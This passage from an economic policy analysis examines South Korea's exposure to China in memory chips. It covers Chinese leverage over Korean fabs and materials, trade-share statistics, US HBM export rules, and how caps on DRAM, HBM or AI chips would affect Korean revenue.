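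The materials also differ in how much they matter for memory chips, which manufacturers build on silicon. Gallium goes mostly into power chips, radio chips and LEDs, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses, so the 2023 controls threaten other Korean industries more than DRAM. Yttrium, one of the seven rare earths, is a bigger worry because its compounds protect etching-chamber parts that plants must keep replacing. The quantities are small enough to stockpile, which limits how quickly a refusal would stop a plant.

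In October 2025 Beijing went much further, with rules that would have required its permission for some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with 256 or more layers. The memory threshold would have covered Samsung's 286-layer and SK Hynix's 321-layer NAND. It didn't obviously apply to DRAM, which doesn't have hundreds of layers. But the logic threshold would have covered the 4-nanometre base die under Samsung's HBM4, and every leading AI processor.

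In November 2025, under a truce with Washington, Beijing suspended those rules until 10 November 2026. It also suspended, until 27 November 2026, a ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States. The truce left the older licensing requirements in place. Both dates have passed, so Korea's position depends on whether Beijing extended the suspensions and on what terms.

Seoul has pledged more than 55 trillion won towards cutting its reliance on China for key industrial materials from 70% to 50% by 2030, which would still leave Korea buying half of them from China. Even ITIF accepts that complete separation from China is unrealistic, particularly for gallium.

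### Whether the plants are hostages

People who call the Korean plants hostages mean that Seoul must stay on good terms with Beijing because Beijing could harm the plants. SK Hynix has a lot of property in China, but less than 1% of its long-term assets were in the United States, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*, a July 2026 opinion piece.

But the plants are useful to China as well. If SK Hynix's share of DRAM output matches its share of revenue, Wuxi makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, roughly as much as CXMT sells. TrendForce estimated in 2018 that China used 20% of the world's DRAM. If that is still roughly right, closing Wuxi would remove DRAM equal to about half of China's consumption, when Chinese phone makers are already refusing to pay Samsung's prices.

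The loss of NAND is harder to estimate. Business Post, cited by TrendForce, puts Xi'an's output at 270,000 wafers a month, nearly three times the capacity that Korean newspapers expect after the upgrade. On either figure, Xi'an is one of the largest NAND sites in the world. Local governments would also lose jobs and tax revenue. The tax is probably substantial this year, since SK Hynix's first-quarter net profit was five times its level a year earlier. How much of that profit it books in China, though, depends on the prices its subsidiaries charge each other.

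Seizing a plant and running it would not avoid these losses for long. American toolmakers would stop sending parts and engineers, and output would fall as the machines wore out. Other foreign manufacturers would become warier of investing in China. Once Beijing had shut the Wuxi plant, it could no longer threaten to do so, and Seoul would have one less reason to cooperate with it.

All this makes a sudden closure very unlikely during a shortage, but Seoul still has to take the possibility into account. If Wuxi earns about $16 billion a quarter, as estimated in the previous section, a 10% chance of losing it for a year amounts to an expected loss of about $6.4 billion. That is not far below what SK Hynix takes in from HBM in a quarter. A Korean minister might accept a good deal of inconvenience to avoid a risk of that size, without Beijing having to act or perhaps even state the threat.

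Beijing also has many options short of closure. It can delay a building permit, send tax inspectors, hold shipments at customs or be slow with visas for Korean engineers. Each step does China little harm, and Beijing can deny any link to policy. During the missile-defence dispute of 2017, Chinese inspectors shut most of the Korean retailer Lotte's stores in China on fire-safety grounds. A fab is more sensitive to delay than a supermarket, since one late chemical delivery can idle a whole production line.

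The companies aren't acting as if they expect Beijing to seize their plants. StorageReview's *SK hynix and Solidigm Split the NAND Map* reports that Solidigm has revived the second Dalian plant after leaving the project idle for about four years, and that full production could begin in the first half of 2027. SK Hynix probably wouldn't add to its property in China if it thought seizure was likely. But companies are used to taking risks for profit, and they may count on Seoul to protect them.

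Beijing should have more leverage over Seoul once the shortage ends. In a glut, Chinese buyers could do without the Wuxi plant much more easily, and CXMT would readily take its customers. Seoul would therefore face less Chinese pressure over a cap negotiated in 2027 than over one negotiated in the next slump.

### A cap aimed at China and a cap on everyone

If Washington and its allies agreed to limit chips made in China, or to cap total output and reserve the remaining chips for one another, Beijing would see the agreement as another export control. Article 48 of China's Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests. Beijing has also punished Korean firms for helping with measures aimed at China, as when it sanctioned American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean in 2025. If Seoul joined such an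 agreement, both the plants and their supplies of materials would be at risk, and the hostage argument would apply in full.

A cap that bound every maker in every country would remove that grievance, but China could still object to high prices, which led to the 2018 inquiry without any discrimination against China. A worldwide ceiling on DRAM wafers would make memory more expensive for Chinese phone and PC makers even if it treated CXMT and Samsung identically. If China had not signed, SAMR could open another inquiry, this time with a published agreement to restrict output as evidence.

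A worldwide cap on HBM or finished AI chips would give Chinese buyers much less reason to complain. A cap on HBM might even help them, by keeping HBM from taking a growing share of the wafers that could make ordinary DRAM. Beijing might still object for strategic reasons if it were trying to build its own AI chips under the same cap.

If China did sign, Beijing would have to let Korean plants comply, and SAMR would need to lift or reinterpret any condition that prevented them from doing so. But Beijing would keep all its powers over the plants and could use them in disputes over details, such as whether Wuxi's wafers count against China's allowance or Korea's. Seoul would do well to settle those details before signing.

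### Evidence that would measure Beijing's hold

SAMR's handling of SK Hynix's application will be the first good test of whether China uses the conditions as a political tool. The regulator would be applying competition law more or less as written if it lifted the price ceiling because Chinese drive makers had caught up. If it instead waits until Seoul has decided something unrelated, such as whether to match a new American control, it is using the conditions politically, and Beijing could also use them to influence South Korea's response to a cap.

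Figures on China's export licences for materials would also help, especially how long Korean applicants wait for yttrium compared with Japanese or European ones, and whether the wait changes after a dispute with Beijing. Chinese customs data on memory chips leaving Wuxi, Xi'an and Dalian would show how much damage an export ban like the one on Nexperia could do. Data on the Korean plants' stocks of Chinese-sourced parts and chemicals would show how long the plants could keep running if Beijing cut off supplies.

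The 2018 memorandum between Samsung and the planning agency may be the most revealing document. If Samsung promised in it to make more DRAM, Beijing has already negotiated a Korean company's output, though to raise it rather than cap it.

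## How much of Korea's chip trade depends on China

In August 2026 South Korea sent $24.4 billion of chips to China and Hong Kong, about a quarter of its exports that month. A year earlier the share was only about a tenth, so the Chinese market matters much more to Seoul now than the 2025 figures suggest. But very little of this trade is in HBM, because American rules stop Korean firms from selling it to Chinese buyers. HBM is the Korean product that a cap on AI chips would be most likely to limit.

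### Why the published shares disagree

Estimates of China's share of Korean chip exports range from 28% to 60%. The highest is AMRO's, based on UN trade data, of about 60% for China and Hong Kong combined over the past decade. The Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, found that China's share fell from 53.1% in 2022 to 40.3% in 2025 while Taiwan's rose from 9.0% to 19.9%, according to Financial News. In August 2026, China and Hong Kong together accounted for 52.3%, or $24.41 billion of $46.67 billion, according to government data reported by 권.

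The lowest estimate is that China took about 28% of South Korea's chip exports in 2025. The Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade (KIET), a state research institute, counted $47.8 billion of chip exports to China that year, according to *Vietnam takes over 14% of South Korea’s chip exports* (Lim, 2026), and AMRO puts the total at $173.4 billion.

Hong Kong probably accounts for most of the gap between the two figures for 2025, because the Bank of Korea seems to include it in China's total and KIET seems to leave it out. *AI가 바꾼 반도체 지도…韓 반도체 수출도 중국서 대만으로 이동* (박, 2026) gives the Bank's figure for total chip exports that year as $184.97 billion. China's 40.3% share of that is about $74.5 billion, nearly $27 billion more than KIET's figure. The two institutions' figures for Taiwan are close, at about $36.8 billion and $36.3 billion, so they can't be counting very different products.

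The government data support this reading. Chip exports to China and Hong Kong rose 299.7% in the year to August 2026, while all chip exports rose 209% (Financial News, 2026). Working backwards gives China and Hong Kong about 40% of chip exports in August 2025, almost exactly the Bank's figure for the whole year.

Trade figures that leave out Hong Kong understate Korea's dependence on China, because the city makes few electronics itself and its traders pass most of the chips on to mainland factories. The trade through Hong Kong is large. In October 2026 Korea exported $27.21 billion of information and communications technology (ICT) goods to the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026). It exported slightly less to the mainland alone across all goods, $26.98 billion, according to 정 (2026), in *1~10월 누적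 수출, 사상 첫 9000억 달러↑…11월 연간 1조 달러 넘는다*. The mainland figure also includes petrochemicals and machinery, so a good part of the ICT goods must have gone to Hong Kong.

The choice of which products to count makes a smaller difference. The Bank's total for 2025 is about 7% higher than AMRO's, and the Bank puts Vietnam's share of Korea's chip exports at 11.4%, while KIET puts it at more than 14%. Such differences could move China's share by a few percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between 28% and 40%.

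| Period | What the series counts as China | Share of Korean chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Past decade | Mainland and Hong Kong | About 60% |
| 2022 | Apparently mainland and Hong Kong | 53.1% |
| 2025 | Apparently mainland and Hong Kong | 40.3% |
| 2025 | Apparently mainland only | About 28% |
| August 2025 | Mainland and Hong Kong | About 40% |
| August 2026 | Mainland and Hong Kong | 52.3% |
| October 2026 | Mainland and Hong Kong | At most 48% |

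The last row is an upper limit because Korea's ICT exports to China and Hong Kong in October included some displays, phones and computers. Even if all $27.21 billion had been chips, they would have been 48% of the $56.47 billion of chips that Korea exported that month. August may therefore have been near a peak, and "about half" describes the autumn of 2026 fairly well, though it may be slightly high.

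### Why the share fell and then rose again

China's share of Korean chip exports fell from 53.1% in 2022 to 40.3% in 2025 because Korea sold more to other countries. The value of its chip sales to China hardly changed, from about $69 billion in 2022, out of a total of about $129 billion, to about $70 billion in 2025, based on AMRO's total for that year. The Bank of Korea links the growth elsewhere to generative AI, which raised demand for HBM and greatly increased Korean memory exports to Taiwan.

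This weakens one argument that Seoul would follow Washington. ITIF expects Korea to lose the Chinese market as local firms mature, and a fall of 13 percentage points in three years looks like the start of that loss. Flat sales are weaker evidence of it, but they are still compatible with ITIF's forecast, since Chinese demand for memory probably grew over those years and Chinese suppliers may have taken the growth.

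China's share recovered in 2026. Chip exports to China and Hong Kong quadrupled in value in the year to August, while exports to everywhere else rose about two and a half times. Most of the difference probably comes from prices. China buys mainly ordinary DRAM and NAND, which became scarce and expensive. HBM customers usually agree prices well in advance, so HBM prices rise more slowly in a shortage.

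A benchmark 8-gigabit DRAM chip cost 292.9% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, and a 128-gigabit NAND chip cost 603.4% more, according to 박 (2026), in *반도체 수출 259% 폭증…10월 ICT 수출 703억 달러 '역대 최대'*. A Chinese customer would have paid nearly four times as much for the same number of those DRAM chips. Higher prices alone could therefore explain almost the whole increase in sales to China. This is an extreme case, because the benchmark DRAM chip is a small, older type, and prices of the newer chips that data centres buy may have risen less.

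Chinese demand has grown too. Global Times says China's AI computing capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026. The newspaper tends to stress how much Korea needs the Chinese market, but the figure is consistent with Chinese technology companies trying to secure memory for years ahead.

By October other buyers were catching up with China. ICT exports to the United States were 522.4% higher than a year earlier, compared with a 213.1% increase for China and Hong Kong. China's share of chip exports can evidently move by several points within a few months, so any one month's figure could mislead negotiators about what Seoul has at stake.

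### Chips that China uses and chips that it passes on

Customs statistics record where a shipment goes, which may not be where anyone uses the chips. Korean memory sent to China might end up in a server in Shanghai, or in a phone assembled in Zhengzhou for an American customer. AMRO describes China as both a final market and an assembly hub. An earlier Bank of Korea study, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Korean Semiconductor Depends on Recovery of Chinese Smartphone Consumption*, found that final demand for Korean chips depended heavily on both the United States and China.

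SK Hynix very probably ships some memory to China for American companies that have their products assembled there. Over the past year, China and Hong Kong took 41% of the memory exports from its plants at Icheon and Cheongju in Korea, and Taiwan took 50%, according to Im (2026), in *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*. Yet the United States accounted for 69% of the company's revenue last year, which leaves at most 31% for all other customers, including those in China. The export and revenue figures cover somewhat different periods, and the revenue figure also includes chips made in China.

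A September 2026 Bank of Korea paper traces the routes by which Korean value added, the part of a product's price that Korea earns after paying for imported inputs, reaches American buyers. The Korean news site Busanhaps reports that in 2022, 18.6% of the Korean computer, electronic and optical products that reached final buyers in the United States went through five South-East Asian countries and 17.0% through China. The newspaper Edaily also reports that South-East Asia had overtaken China as a route.

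Across all industries, the share of Korean intermediate goods reaching the United States through China fell from 10.7% to 6.8% over six years, while the share going through South-East Asia rose from 4.9% to 8.3%. Manufacturers had evidently begun moving final assembly out of China before the AI boom.

The 17.0% is a share of what reaches the United States, not the share of its Korean chip imports that China re-exports. Calculating that share would also require knowing how much China passes on to every other country. The data stop in 2022, before HBM became a large business, and cover many products besides chips. They show that some of Korea's trade with China serves American demand, but not how much does in 2026.

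Sales to Vietnam, by contrast, make China's share look too small, because some of what Korea sells there ends up in China. Of the value that Korea earned from electronics exports to Vietnam in 2022, 21.0% ended in American final demand and 19.4% in Chinese, according to *'커넥트국가' 베트남 몸값↑…韓 수출 3분의 1 美·中으로* (홍, 2026). Six years earlier the shares were 12.8% and 11.2%. If the 2022 share for China still held in 2025 and applied to chips, nearly $5 billion of the $24.6 billion in chips that Korea sent to Vietnam would have served Chinese demand. That would add less than three percentage points to China's share.

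Vietnam also packages and tests chips. Lim reports that Korean companies there exported $14.3 billion worth in 2025, nearly ten times the 2019 figure, and that 90.8% of this was memory. Korea could therefore move at least some of the packaging and assembly now done in China to Vietnam, though the Bank of Korea warns that the US could tighten its origin rules for goods that pass through countries like Vietnam.

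How much harm Beijing could do if it objected to a cap depends partly on whether the chips are re-exported or sold to Chinese buyers. China could block both kinds of shipment. If it blocked memory for phones assembled for export, Chinese factories would sit idle and their foreign customers would have another reason to leave. Korea could in time sell to those customers in Vietnam or India instead. It would find it harder to replace Chinese cloud companies and phone brands, because their demand would not move with the assembly lines.

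### Where Korea's HBM goes

Most Korean HBM goes to TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan. According to the July study covered by 박, Taiwan's share of Korea's memory exports rose from 6.6% in 2022 to 28.6% in 2025, while China's fell from 71.5% to 50.1%. The Bank of Korea says much of the HBM sent to Taiwan ultimately goes to the United States.

Taiwan's share is only a rough guide to HBM exports, because Taiwanese companies also build a large part of the world's servers and buy ordinary DRAM for them. SK Hynix sends half of its Korean plants' memory exports to Taiwan, but HBM made up only about 14% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on Bernstein and TrendForce figures. Even if HBM's share was considerably higher earlier in the year, much of what SK Hynix ships to Taiwan must be ordinary memory.

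China's share of Korea's AI-related exports, a wider group of goods than chips, fell from 33.3% in 2023 to 26.8% in the year to June 2026. The American share rose from 9.8% to 15.8% and Taiwan's from 8% to 14.8%. The Bank of Korea now worries more about American technology companies than about China, and it lists a cut in those companies' investment as one of the main risks to Korean exports, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026).

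A cap on AI chips would deliberately bring about something close to that risk, which supports the view that Seoul would have reasons to resist a cap even if it had no chip plants or chip sales in China.

### What American rules let Korean firms sell

On 2 December 2024, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule restricting HBM sales to China. Sellers had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM, and Samsung reportedly rushed millions of stacks to China in those weeks. The rule covers HBM made in Korea because the manufacturers use American tools and software. Since then, Korean firms have needed an American licence to ship controlled HBM to China, and BIS's general policy is to refuse one.

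BIS controls any HBM stack whose bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack moves at least 1,200 gigabytes a second. If it covers about 120 square millimetres, that is about 10 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, or five times the limit. BIS said when it issued the rule that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

A narrow exception lets suppliers ship high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks scoring below 3.3 to packaging plants in China without a licence if the buyer and the plant meet certain conditions. In practice, these stacks are several generations old and of little use for a leading AI chip.

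The rule treats a separate HBM stack differently from one that TSMC has already packaged with a processor. Once HBM is part of an AI chip, the American rules on AI chips apply to the whole package. Korean HBM can therefore enter China legally inside an Nvidia processor, and it would appear in Korean trade figures as a sale to Taiwan.

Washington has tightened and loosened its rules on that route several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell the H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, which carries six stacks of HBM3E, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule to consider such sales case by case. Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of these chips.

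None of these changes lifted the restriction on separate stacks, although Chinese officials pressed for relief from it in the 2025 trade talks. The rules let Samsung and SK Hynix sell most Chinese customers as much ordinary DRAM, graphics memory and NAND as they like. To sell these products to companies on certain American blacklists, such as Huawei, they need a licence if the products were made with American technology, as nearly all are.

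The half of Korea's memory exports that went to China in 2025 must have been almost entirely ordinary memory. The restriction has already partly separated HBM from the rest of Korea's memory trade with China, as an HBM cap would require. Korean firms have had two years to find other buyers for their HBM, and they would lose very few HBM sales to China under a cap.

If Washington and Beijing negotiated a cap together, though, Beijing might ask for an end to the restriction on HBM sales to China. Korea could then gain Chinese customers for HBM while agreeing to limit how much it made. Those customers would be worth less under a fixed limit, because each stack sold in China would leave one fewer to sell to Nvidia.

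### Chinese requests for ten-year contracts

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, three of China's largest technology companies, have reportedly asked Samsung for ten-year contracts to supply memory for their AI servers (Shaik, 2026, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung*). Memory makers have traditionally sold on much shorter contracts, often setting prices every quarter. Unless the American rules change, the contracts could cover server DRAM and storage but not HBM sold on its own.

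The requests for supply until 2036 are weak evidence against ITIF's forecast, since a buyer that expected Chinese suppliers to replace Samsung within a few years would have little reason to make them. The evidence is weak because a buyer risks little by asking during a shortage and may hope to renegotiate or cancel when memory becomes plentiful. Large advance payments or minimum purchases would show a much firmer commitment.

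If Samsung did sign, the contracts would make some caps harder for Seoul to accept. An HBM cap would not conflict with them, but a cap on DRAM wafers could leave Samsung unable to meet all its obligations, forcing it to choose between disappointing Chinese cloud companies and American ones. Each of the three Chinese buyers is important enough for Beijing to take up its complaint. Any agreement on a DRAM cap would need rules on whether existing contracts had priority and whether a government order to cut production excused a late delivery.

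### A quarter of all exports, and the part that an HBM cap would touch

Chips made up 51.8% of Korea's exports in November 2026, or $62.98 billion of $121.64 billion, according to 박 (2026), *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. If 45% to 50% of those chips went to China and Hong Kong, that trade was worth 23% to 26% of all Korean exports. The equivalent share was 25% in August and at most 24% in October. This is the best statistical support for the forecast that Seoul would stall, because few governments would knowingly put a quarter of their exports at risk for an agreement on AI.

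The figure was much lower in 2025, when chips were 24.4% of exports. If 40.3% of those chips went to China and Hong Kong, they made up about 10% of all exports. Much of the increase since then comes from higher memory prices and could reverse if they fall. Kim Yang-paeng, a researcher at KIET, told 권 that it is unusual for chips to make up more than 40% of exports and that their share will probably fall once HBM prices settle or the shortage ends. A cap negotiated after that would put a smaller part of Korea's income from China at risk, but Beijing could then do without Korean memory more easily.

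Export figures also understate how much the firms depend on Chinese customers, because they leave out chips that are both made and sold in China. When SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and sells it to a Chinese phone maker, for example, the sale doesn't count as a Korean export. But a lost export probably matters more to the Korean government than a lost sale of the same size from Wuxi, because much of the work and tax revenue from the Wuxi sale stays in China.

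HBM is a much smaller business than ordinary memory, and largely separate from it. Bernstein estimates that the two Korean firms earned $16.3 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. Korea's chip exports averaged about $53.5 billion a month in August and September, and its total exports about $110 billion. HBM was therefore roughly a tenth of chip exports and 5% of all exports. Chip sales to China and Hong Kong were about five times as large as HBM sales.

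A cap on all DRAM wafers would cover both HBM and the ordinary DRAM that China buys. A cap on HBM alone would directly limit only the 5%, most of which goes to TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan and then to American customers. Among Korea's sales to China, it would directly affect only the few old or specially licensed HBM stacks that American rules still allow.

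## Whether a cap would cost Korea money

A cap on output could raise or lower Korea's chip income. If it limited all DRAM, prices would probably rise enough for Samsung and SK Hynix to earn more for a year or two, with buyers in China and elsewhere paying more. If it limited only HBM, the two firms would use the spare wafers to make ordinary DRAM, and the fall in its price could cost them more than the lost HBM sales. A cap that stopped companies from building data centres would cost Samsung and SK Hynix the most.

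### When selling less brings in more

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers react to price. At an elasticity of -0.5, a 1% price rise cuts the quantity they buy by about 0.5%. If the elasticity is a constant e and a cap reduces the quantity sold to a fraction q of what it would have been, the price is multiplied by q^(1/e) and the seller's revenue by q^(1+1/e). Revenue rises if e is between -1 and 0, because the higher price more than makes up for the lost sales, and falls if e is below -1.

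A 20% cut is a realistic example. SK Hynix's finance chief expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25% in 2027, so freezing output at the 2026 level would leave about 20% less DRAM than the industry plans to sell.

| Price elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| -0.25 | +144% | +95% |
| -0.5 | +56% | +25% |
| -1 | +25% | none |
| -1.5 | +16% | -7% |
| -2 | +12% | -11% |

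The gains on one side of -1 are much larger than the losses on the other, so if Seoul had no idea which side memory was on, a freeze on all DRAM would look like a fairly good bet, at least by this formula.

The firms don't already cut output to raise their revenue because a firm cutting alone bears the whole loss of sales but shares the benefit of higher prices with its rivals. If Samsung, with about 38% of DRAM revenue, cut its output by 20% and nobody else did, total output would fall by roughly 7.6%. At an elasticity of -0.5, the price would rise by 17%, so Samsung's revenue would fall by about 6% while its rivals' rose by 17%. The firms would need to cut together, but competition law forbids them from agreeing to do so, and China opened an inquiry in 2018 merely on suspicion that they had. An international cap would provide a lawful way for them to cut output together.

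### When the cap also reduces demand

The formula assumes that buyers want as much memory as before at any given price. That may be wrong for a cap meant to slow AI. A data centre needs processors, HBM, ordinary DRAM and storage drives together, and a company that can't get the processors has no use for the rest.

Suppose demand at any given price falls to a fraction a of its old level. Revenue is then multiplied by q^(1+1/e) × a^(-1/e). At an elasticity of -0.5, with output down by 20%, a fall in demand of about 11% cancels the 25% gain. If demand also falls by 20%, the price stays the same and revenue falls by 20%. The worst case for Korea is a cap that reduces demand for ordinary DRAM without limiting its supply. A 20% fall in demand would then cut both price and revenue by 36%.

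A cap would put a lot of Korea's income at risk. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. HBM is only a small part of that memory spending. If a halt to new AI chips stopped those companies from building data centers, Korea's biggest loss would probably be in sales of ordinary memory.

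Where the cap applies also determines who can charge more. A cap on finished AI chips would make processors scarce, so Nvidia and TSMC could raise their prices. Samsung and SK Hynix would get fewer orders for HBM, with no HBM shortage to push up its price. A cap on HBM would create that shortage and let the Korean firms charge more. Seoul should therefore prefer an HBM cap to an equally severe chip cap, even though the HBM cap directly restricts its companies.

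### Prices and volumes in the 2026 shortage

Chip scarcity has been extremely profitable for Samsung and SK Hynix so far. Samsung's chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The entire company, including phones and televisions, made 43.6 trillion won in all of 2025 (Samsung, 2026). SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) reports that this profit was 632% higher than a year earlier. With margins this high, costs matter little, and whatever raises revenue raises profit by nearly the same amount.

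The value of Korea's chip exports rose 259% in the year to October, and most of the increase came from higher prices. The volume of computer, electronic and optical exports, which include chips, rose 51% over the same period, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026). If chip volumes grew at the same rate, chip prices rose to about 2.4 times their level a year earlier. That category also includes slower-growing products such as displays, so chip volumes may have grown faster and prices somewhat less.

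Brokers cited in 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스, 4분기 영업이익 100兆↑…줄지어 전망 상향*, estimate that SK Hynix's average DRAM price also rose faster than its shipments, by nearly 30% in the third quarter alone compared with about 10% for shipments.

The size of the price rise gives a clue about elasticity, though it is an imperfect test of a cap. Output grew during 2026 and demand grew faster, whereas a cap would hold output down regardless of demand. If the elasticity were -1.5, then for prices to rise to 2.4 times their earlier level while volume rose to 1.5 times, buyers would have had to want about 5.5 times as much memory as a year earlier at the old prices. At -0.5, they would have had to want 2.3 times as much. TrendForce expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to roughly double in 2026, and part of the increase is paying for higher memory prices. Demand growing to 2.3 times its level in a year is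 already hard to believe, and 5.5 times looks far-fetched.

AMRO's own history of the memory market suggests that demand is not very sensitive to price, although AMRO calls demand from data centres, consumer electronics and electric vehicles "highly price-elastic", without giving a number. Memory prices roughly halved in the slumps it describes. At an elasticity of -1.5, prices would halve only if supply reached 2.8 times what buyers wanted at the old price, which is far more than chipmakers would overbuild by mistake. At -0.5, supply would need to exceed demand at the old price by about 40%, and at -0.25 by about 19%.

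AMRO may still be right about finished products. It makes the remark while discussing American tariffs on servers, phones and other goods that contain Korean chips, and shoppers may well put off buying a phone whose price has risen 10%. But memory is only part of a phone's cost. If it were a fifth, a 10% rise in memory prices would add 2% to the cost of the phone. As a rule of thumb, when manufacturers can't easily use less memory per device, the price elasticity of demand for memory is the elasticity for the device multiplied by memory's share of the device's cost.

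The same rule suggests that demand for memory gets more elastic as memory gets more expensive. If the elasticity for data centres were -1.5, a made-up figure, and memory were 47% of spending, the elasticity for memory would be about -0.7, and a cap on all DRAM would raise revenue. At 68% of spending, it would be about -1.0, and the cap would no longer raise revenue. TrendForce's forecasts also imply that the cloud companies will spend about 9% less in 2027 on everything except memory, so they are already cutting other purchases to pay for memory.

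Phone makers are closer to the limit of what they can pay for memory. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports, citing TrendForce, that phone production keeps shrinking as memory costs rise, while PC makers keep buying because they expect tighter supply in 2027. Server makers still can't get enough memory. Prices have started to react, with the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rising only from $45 in July to $51 in November and the benchmark NAND chip becoming about 8% cheaper in November, according to 박.

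The evidence from 2026 doesn't support AMRO's claim for servers and partly supports it for phones, while 2027 remains uncertain. Demand is surely more elastic over a longer period, because engineers can redesign products and software to use less memory. A cap on all DRAM would therefore probably be most profitable for Korea at the start.

### The production cuts of 2023

The memory makers' cuts in 2023 are a closer precedent, since they did hold back supply. SK Hynix and Micron had begun cutting by the start of the year. Samsung did not follow until April, when it announced a "meaningful" reduction without giving a figure. Its chip division lost about 4.6 trillion won in the first quarter and 3.8 trillion in the third. According to Samsung's third-quarter results, reproduced in TechPowerUp (2023), the memory business reduced its losses as average prices rose somewhat and it sold more high-value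 products.

The firms cut output because they thought they would lose less money that way, which fits inelastic demand. Customers had warehouses full of chips, and a lower price would not have persuaded many of them to buy more. But the cuts also saved money on chips that were selling for less than they cost to make, and AI companies were starting to order more memory during 2023, so it isn't possible to say how much of the recovery the cuts caused. The episode suggests that Korean chipmakers will accept lower output quite readily when prices are low. A cap proposed in a slump would meet less resistance from them than one proposed now, when each wafer is so profitable.

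### How long-term contracts would limit the gain

Samsung and SK Hynix have already sold much of their future output on terms that limit price rises. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and include deposits to make sure the customers buy (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). Samsung will probably enter 2027 with about 80% of its planned memory output under long-term contracts (Li, *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT*, 2026). Across the DRAM market, price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy (TrendForce figures in Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026).

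These ceilings would make the revenue gain much smaller. Suppose half of sales are at a price that can't rise, and the firms cut deliveries to all customers by 20%. With an elasticity of -0.5, the price on the other half rises by 56% as before, but total revenue rises by only 2.5%, compared with 25% without the ceilings.

The firms could instead fill all their contracts and cut sales only to buyers without them. Those buyers would get 40% less and pay nearly three times as much, and total revenue would rise by about a third. In practice the gain would be smaller, since phone and PC makers could not afford such prices. Many of these buyers would probably be Chinese phone makers, so the most profitable way for Korea to carry out a DRAM cap could easily start a quarrel with Beijing.

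Even if income rose, not everyone in Korea would benefit. Higher prices would support the trade balance. Korea's current-account surplus reached a record $61.5 billion in September, according to *반도체 호조에 9월 경상수지 흑자 사상 첫 600억달러 돌파* (홍, 2026). The government would also collect more tax on profits. But the firms would need fewer new production lines, so construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose work. Part of the extra profit would also go to shareholders abroad. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026.

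### A cap on HBM alone

If a cap froze HBM at its 2026 level, Samsung and SK Hynix would have spare wafers in 2027 and use them for ordinary DRAM. A single company might even welcome the change. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). DDR5 at $51 for 16 gigabits costs about $3.20 a gigabit. HBM needs at least three times as much silicon per bit, so at these prices a wafer of DDR5 brings in about 1.7 to 3.2 times as much as a wafer of HBM4. Large customers may pay less than $51 for DDR5, which would narrow the gap.

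The firms have acted as if this were roughly right. In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both were putting their flexible capacity into DDR5 and similar products while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised. But on the same day, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) described HBM as the product with the bigger margins, and said makers were turning to it as DRAM's price rises slowed. SK Hynix's finance chief came closer to settling the matter in October, when he told investors that the HBM terms agreed for 2027 would significantly narrow the profit gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Since ordinary DRAM is so profitable, he probably meant that HBM has been the less profitable of the two.

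If every maker moves wafers to ordinary DRAM at once, the extra supply lowers its price, and total DRAM revenue can fall. Suppose the industry starts 100 DRAM wafers, and HBM would have grown from 20 of them to 30 in 2027, in line with TrendForce's forecast. The figure of 100 is invented, as in the earlier Wuxi example. The cap keeps HBM at 20, so ordinary DRAM gets 80 wafers instead of 70, about 14% more. At an elasticity of -0.5, the price of ordinary DRAM is 23% lower than it would have been, and revenue from it is 12.5% lower. Including the lost HBM sales, at the prices above, total DRAM revenue is 15% to 17% lower than without the cap. At an elasticity of -1.5, the loss is between nothing and 3%.

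Inelastic demand therefore makes a cap on all DRAM profitable for Korea but a cap on HBM alone expensive, because the additional supply of ordinary DRAM drives its price down so far.

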